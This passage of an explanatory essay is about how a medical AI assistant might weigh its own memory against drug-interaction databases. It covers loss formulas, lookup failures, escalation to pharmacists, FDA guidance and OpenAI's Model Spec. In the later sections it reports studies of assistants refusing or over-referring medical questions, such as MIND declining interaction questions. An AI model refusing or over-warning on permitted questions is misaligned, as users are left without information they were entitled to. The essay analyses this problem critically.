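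The assistant also has to notice a conflict before it can show it, and models are unreliable at this even when they have been given both claims. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites research in which leading models often ignored contradictions between documents and gave overconfident answers. In one part of the benchmark from *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered 87–90% of questions correctly when its sources agreed, but only 32–68%, depending on the set-up, when they conflicted.

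Escalation brings in someone who can look up the label and ask about the patient. In this example, pharmacists would receive 108 questions to find nine wrong records, or 12 questions per wrong record. Most of the referrals would result from errors in the model's memory. Pharmacists could start to treat them like false alerts, and some patients would wait for an answer that was already correct in the record.

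Escalation, unlike the other policies, can get a wrong record corrected for everyone, because a pharmacist who confirms the mistake can report it to the editors. An assistant that quietly overrules the record may help the woman with the new prescription, but the next user's assistant will find the same mistake.

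## Deciding when an assistant should defer

A developer has to decide when the assistant should consult a database and what it should do when the database's answer differs from the model's own. Both decisions depend on how often each source is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### When to consult a source

An assistant should consult a source when

expected loss from memory alone > expected loss with the source + cost of consulting it

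Expected loss is the average harm per question over many similar questions. With or without the source, it is

expected loss = p·m·M + (1 − p)·f·F

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Share of questions in which the combination poses a real problem for the person asking |
| m | Share of those problems that the assistant misses |
| f | Share of harmless combinations that it warns about |
| M | Average harm from a missed warning |
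| F | Average harm from a false alert |

M has to include the many misses that injure nobody, which would be most misses for clarithromycin taken with simvastatin. F also averages over very different mistakes, since one false alert may lead to a phone call to a pharmacist and another may lead someone to stop a vital medicine. An ordinary accuracy score weights all these errors equally.

As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose 20 of 1,000 questions involve a real problem. From memory, the assistant misses 30% of the problems and warns about 10% of the harmless combinations, which makes 6 misses and 98 false alerts. With the source, it misses 10% and warns about 20%, which makes 2 misses and 196 false alerts. Consulting the source therefore prevents 4 misses but adds 98 false alerts. Even if the lookup takes no time or money, it is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 25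 times as much harm as a false alert. There was a similar trade-off when GPT-4o searched the web.

A lookup is useful only if it can change the answer, which it may do even when a model is confident. In *ColdDDI*, Claude rated many interacting pairs of medicines as unlikely to interact. A single lookup uses few resources, so a developer can have the software run one whenever a question names two medicines, however sure the model is.

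### When a step in the lookup fails

A lookup has five steps that can fail, from deciding to query the database to reading the reply. If each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

Even with a perfect database, an assistant that treated every failed lookup as a sign of safety would then miss 23% of problems. A model that missed only 15% from memory would do better without the database. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

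Failures do less damage when the software detects them. If the software can't match a name, it can report an error instead of an empty result, and the assistant can ask the user to read the name from the box. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives a similar example in which a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The assistant should ask for the name of the medicine, and guessing that it is ibuprofen counts as a violation.

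### Combining memory with a database

An assistant can warn whenever either the model or the database flags a problem, instead of choosing between them. Suppose the model misses 10% of real problems, the database misses 20%, and their errors are independent. Both then miss the same problem only 2% of the time (0.1 × 0.2). But this approach also produces more false alerts. If the model flags 10% of harmless pairs and the database flags 30%, the assistant warns about 37% of them (1 − 0.9 × 0.7).

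The table applies these assumed rates to 1,000 drug pairs, of which 20 pose a real problem.

| The assistant warns when | Problems missed, of 20 | False alerts, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| The model objects | 2 | 98 |
| The database objects | 4 | 294 |
| Either objects | 0.4 | 363 |
| Both object | 5.6 | 29 |

Warning when either the model or the database flags an interaction catches 1.6 more problems than relying on the model alone, but it adds about 265 false alerts, or roughly 165 for each extra problem caught. That could be worthwhile for interactions that can kill, but not for those that call only for monitoring. A developer might therefore let either source trigger a warning about a severe interaction and require more evidence for a mild one.

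The 2% figure is probably too low, because the model's misses and the database's are unlikely to be independent. Models learn from public text, which includes many of the labels and articles that database editors read, so a danger that few people have written about is likely to be missing from both the model and the database. Together they would miss 5% of problems if the database lacked half of those the model misses, and 10%, the same as the model alone, if it lacked all of them.

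False alerts would probably overlap as well, which would lower the combined rate. If the database flagged every harmless pair that the model flags, the rate would be 30% instead of 37%. But overlap makes agreement between the model and the database weaker evidence. When both repeat the same unsupported sentence from a label, an assistant that cites them as two sources counts the same evidence twice. A developer can measure the overlap by testing both on the same cases, as long as experts, not the database, supply the correct answers.

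### What strengthens and weakens the case

An assistant has the most reason to defer to a database when the question has one definite answer that editors keep up to date and few other texts mention, such as the advice on taking bosutinib with an acid suppressant. But editors are also less likely to have assessed a rare drug combination, so rarity strengthens the case for deferring only up to a point.

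Missing a danger is worse when the harm is severe or irreversible, which is a reason to consult the database and pass on any warning it returns. But the assistant should not take a missing entry to mean that there is no danger. If model memory indicates that two medicines can cause fatal bleeding when combined and the database has no entry for them, the assistant should still mention the danger and explain that it could not confirm it.

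The case for deferring to a database is weaker when the answer depends on the patient. A record can give the dose limit for severe kidney disease, but the assistant has to find out whether the user has it. The case is also weaker when the evidence is contested, because the answer then depends partly on which database the developer bought. Gaps in coverage weaken it too, since an empty result gives the assistant nothing to defer to.

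Even a good source can be useless when there is no time to consult it. A person who is struggling to breathe after taking two medicines needs an ambulance, whether or not a database lists the combination.

### Four test questions

The woman who takes Zocor and has a new prescription for clarithromycin is the easy case. A lookup will seldom change the answer, but it takes little effort and gives the assistant exact wording and a source she can show to a pharmacist. The assistant should tell her that the usual advice is to pause the statin during the antibiotic course, and that she should call the pharmacist or prescriber before taking the first antibiotic tablet. It should also ask whether her doctor has already told her to pause the statin.

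Atorvastatin with the anticoagulant dabigatran is a harder case because Micromedex advised avoiding the combination, while Lexicomp and Drugs.com advised no action. An assistant connected to only one of these databases would answer confidently and could not detect the disagreement.

If the assistant has access to all three databases and follows the strictest advice, it will warn the patient whenever any one of them contains a warning. Among the 107 pairs that Shareef and colleagues found in all three, the strictest advice would have been to avoid the combination or replace a drug for at least 25 pairs and possibly as many as 51. The assistant should instead report the disagreement briefly and refer the patient to a pharmacist, who can compare the evidence and check the patient's other risks. It should also tell the patient not to stop dabigatran in the meantime, since stopping could allow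 a clot to form.

If no database lists a supplement, the assistant has only its memory and whatever it can find about the ingredients. It can look up each ingredient, but the label may be incomplete, as it was for the joint supplement with two undeclared drugs. If model memory includes a plausible mechanism, the assistant can mention it as a possibility.

The right level of caution then depends on the prescription medicine. Like Bogaard's team, an assistant could warn more readily about drugs with little room for error. It might suggest that someone on warfarin ask a pharmacist before starting the supplement, and give a milder caution to someone whose medicine has a wide safety margin.

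Interactions between recreational and prescription drugs are an exception to the usual practice of deferring to the database. The best reference that researchers tested lacked most of the interactions they had collected from published literature, and a model may have learned about some of these. The assistant should therefore pass on a warning from memory even if the database returns nothing, and say that the warning comes from memory.

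Refusing to answer would be a mistake, because the person may take the drugs anyway. OpenAI tells its models not to help with illegal activity, but also not to ask about a user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. A warning about a dangerous combination is safety information whatever the user intends. If the person has already taken both drugs, the assistant should first ask about symptoms.

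### What to say when a search finds nothing

An assistant can explain what "no interaction found" means only if the software reports why it found nothing. A useful reply would include the names the software matched, whether the database covers both substances, any finding that the pair needs no action, and the date of the last update.

The assistant can then choose its words accordingly:

| What the software reports | What the assistant can tell the user |
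|---|---|
| Editors assessed the pair and advise no action | The database advises no special precautions for most people |
| Both medicines are in the database, but there is no record for the pair | The search found no known interaction, which doesn't prove that the combination is safe |
| The database doesn't cover one of them | Nobody has checked this combination in the source, so the result says nothing about safety |
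| A name didn't match, or the service was down | The check did not take place |

OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty in everyday language and to avoid percentages unless someone requests them. When a database search returns nothing, the most useful way to do this is to say what the database lacks. An assistant that says "The database doesn't include this supplement" instead of "I'm not completely sure" gives the user something to ask a pharmacist about.

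### When to refuse and when to hand over

An assistant can also decline to answer. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, 960 prompts based on 60 invented cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care. The tool declined to choose a level of urgency in 65 responses (6.8%). All 65 concerned cases that listed symptoms but no objective clinical data, and the patients could all stay at home or wait for a routine appointment, so declining withheld reassurance but never hid an emergency.

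A refusal still leaves the user without an answer, and excluding refusals can inflate a system's score. On clear-cut cases, OpenEvidence was right in 71.3% of the 449 responses that gave a level. Counting its 31 refusals on such cases as failures would lower that figure to about 67%. Jia and colleagues recommend treating refusals as a separate outcome.

Adding objective data to the cases reduced both kinds of error. The share of emergencies OpenEvidence rated as less urgent fell from 25% to zero, and the share of home cases it rated as too urgent fell from 79% to 58%. More caution usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so this is a good reason to ask for a missing fact before refusing or warning. However, the study tested triage rather than drug interactions, and a patient at home may not have such data.

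Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026), in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, tested MIND, a system that refused more often. MIND answers patients' questions about the antidepressant escitalopram using only educational material from seven sources. It answered 38 of 50 questions and reported that no answer was available for the other 12. It generally could not answer questions about drug interactions.

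Hish and colleagues consider this appropriate, because the answer usually depends on the patient and should come from a clinician. But MIND refused because its documents didn't contain the answers, not because of any assessment of risk. It also found nothing on whether escitalopram would change a person's personality, but it answered a question about taking the drug with aspirin and two other medicines, and warned about bleeding. A developer who wants clinicians to handle certain questions should choose those questions deliberately, since the gaps in the documents will not match them.

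The restricted sources also did not make MIND's answers clearly safer. Ten psychiatrists rated its answers safe 84% of the time and ChatGPT's 83% of the time on the same 38 questions. The researchers collected the answers in mid-2025, so the comparison may not hold for newer versions of ChatGPT.

The psychiatrists also thought that patients should discuss 84.5% of the questions with a doctor. Neither system's referrals correlated significantly with the psychiatrists' views on which questions needed a doctor. An assistant that followed the psychiatrists would refer users to a doctor for most questions, and people might learn to ignore the advice, as clinicians ignore routine alerts. The volume would also be a problem. If 1% of the more than 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day called a pharmacist, pharmacists would receive over 400,000 extra calls a day.

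A referral is most useful when the other person can do something the assistant can't, such as check a recent potassium result or change the prescription. A pharmacist is a good choice when sources conflict, when the medicine has little room for error, or when a severe warning may not apply to this patient. The assistant should also suggest what to do until the pharmacist answers, because delay can do harm. The Philadelphia trial was ended over that concern.

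An assistant should respond to an emergency before looking anything up. If someone has collapsed, is having a seizure, can't breathe properly or is bleeding heavily, the assistant should say in its first sentence that they need an ambulance, and explain the interaction later.

### What lookups cost

The cost of consulting a database includes the licence. If a commercial licence costs a developer $200,000 a year, it adds two cents to each question when users ask 10 million questions a year, but $2 when they ask 100,000. A small developer has a strong incentive to use a free source instead, but the free sources researchers have tested had large gaps. The rule can lead a developer to choose a worse database, or none, because it has few users.

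Delay matters less for a single pair than for a long list, unless the tool can check the whole list at once. Asking the user for more facts also takes time, and some people will leave before answering.

After launch, someone has to install updates, notice when a source stops publishing them and confirm that brand names still match. The developer should also retest the assistant with known dangerous and harmless pairs after any change to the model, the database or the software between them. A change of this kind disabled Boston's amiodarone alert.

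Over-warning is the hardest drawback to measure because it harms users. A developer can count licence fees but will seldom hear from a patient who needlessly gave up a useful medicine. The formula includes this harm as F, and a developer who leaves F out will always have a reason to add another source of warnings.

### What OpenAI and the FDA ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* contains an informal version of the decision rule. OpenAI asks its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user. They should first try to fill gaps from the conversation or from trusted outside sources, and ask the user only if they are still unsure. That order suits facts about medicines, which a database may contain. It works less well for facts about the patient, such as kidney disease or a doctor's earlier instructions, which often only the user can supply.

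On medical questions, the Spec asks models to give information without the definitive advice that a licensed professional should give. An assistant can comply by reporting what the simvastatin label advises and telling the woman to confirm it with her pharmacist. The Spec also asks for more caution when a mistake could do serious harm, and ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

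When to decline depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, which the ranking does not specify. Suppose a hedged right answer scores 0.8 points and no answer scores zero. If a hedged wrong answer loses 5 points, the model should answer only when it is at least about 86% sure. If it loses half a point, about 38% is enough. Both sets of values fit the ranking, so a developer still has to decide how bad a wrong answer about medicines would be.

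The Spec classes these instructions about uncertainty as guidelines, the lowest of its five levels of authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several later changes to the text, including a section added in August 2026 called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, not a claim that its models already behave this way.

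US regulation takes a different approach and asks whether a clinician can check the software's advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains when such software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. It has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, studies and guidelines.
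3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It allows the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations.

The guidance includes interaction checkers for clinicians among its examples of software that can qualify. FDA says that software with interaction alerts should link directly to a trusted, current source, such as DailyMed for drug labels. It also recommends telling the clinician about missing or unexpected data, which would include a medicine that the software failed to recognise.

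Model memory fits the fourth criterion poorly. A model can write a plausible explanation for a remembered claim, but a clinician can't trace the claim to the text it came from. A database record with cited studies gives the clinician something to check. The criterion is therefore a reason to use and show a source even when the model would have given the same answer from memory.

However, people who can review the evidence don't always do so, as Lyell's students showed. FDA recognises this automation bias and considers it worse when a decision is urgent. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion and remains a medical device. The 2022 guidance placed this limit under the third criterion. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the move leaves the agency's overall approach unchanged,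 and the guidance still doesn't explain which decisions count as time-critical.

The four criteria apply only to software for health professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, but the FDA keeps a list of lower-risk software for which it does not intend to enforce the device rules. The list includes software that gives patients information about drug interactions based on their age, sex, diagnosis and current medicines, and software that looks up whether the literature reports an interaction between a herb and a drug.

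The list describes fairly simple products, and its latest dated entry is from 2016. It is unclear whether the list would cover an assistant that discusses a patient's symptoms and recommends pausing a medicine. An interaction checker for clinicians stays outside the device rules only if it shows the basis for its advice. The listed software for patients doesn't have to meet this condition, although patients are less able than clinicians to notice wrong advice.
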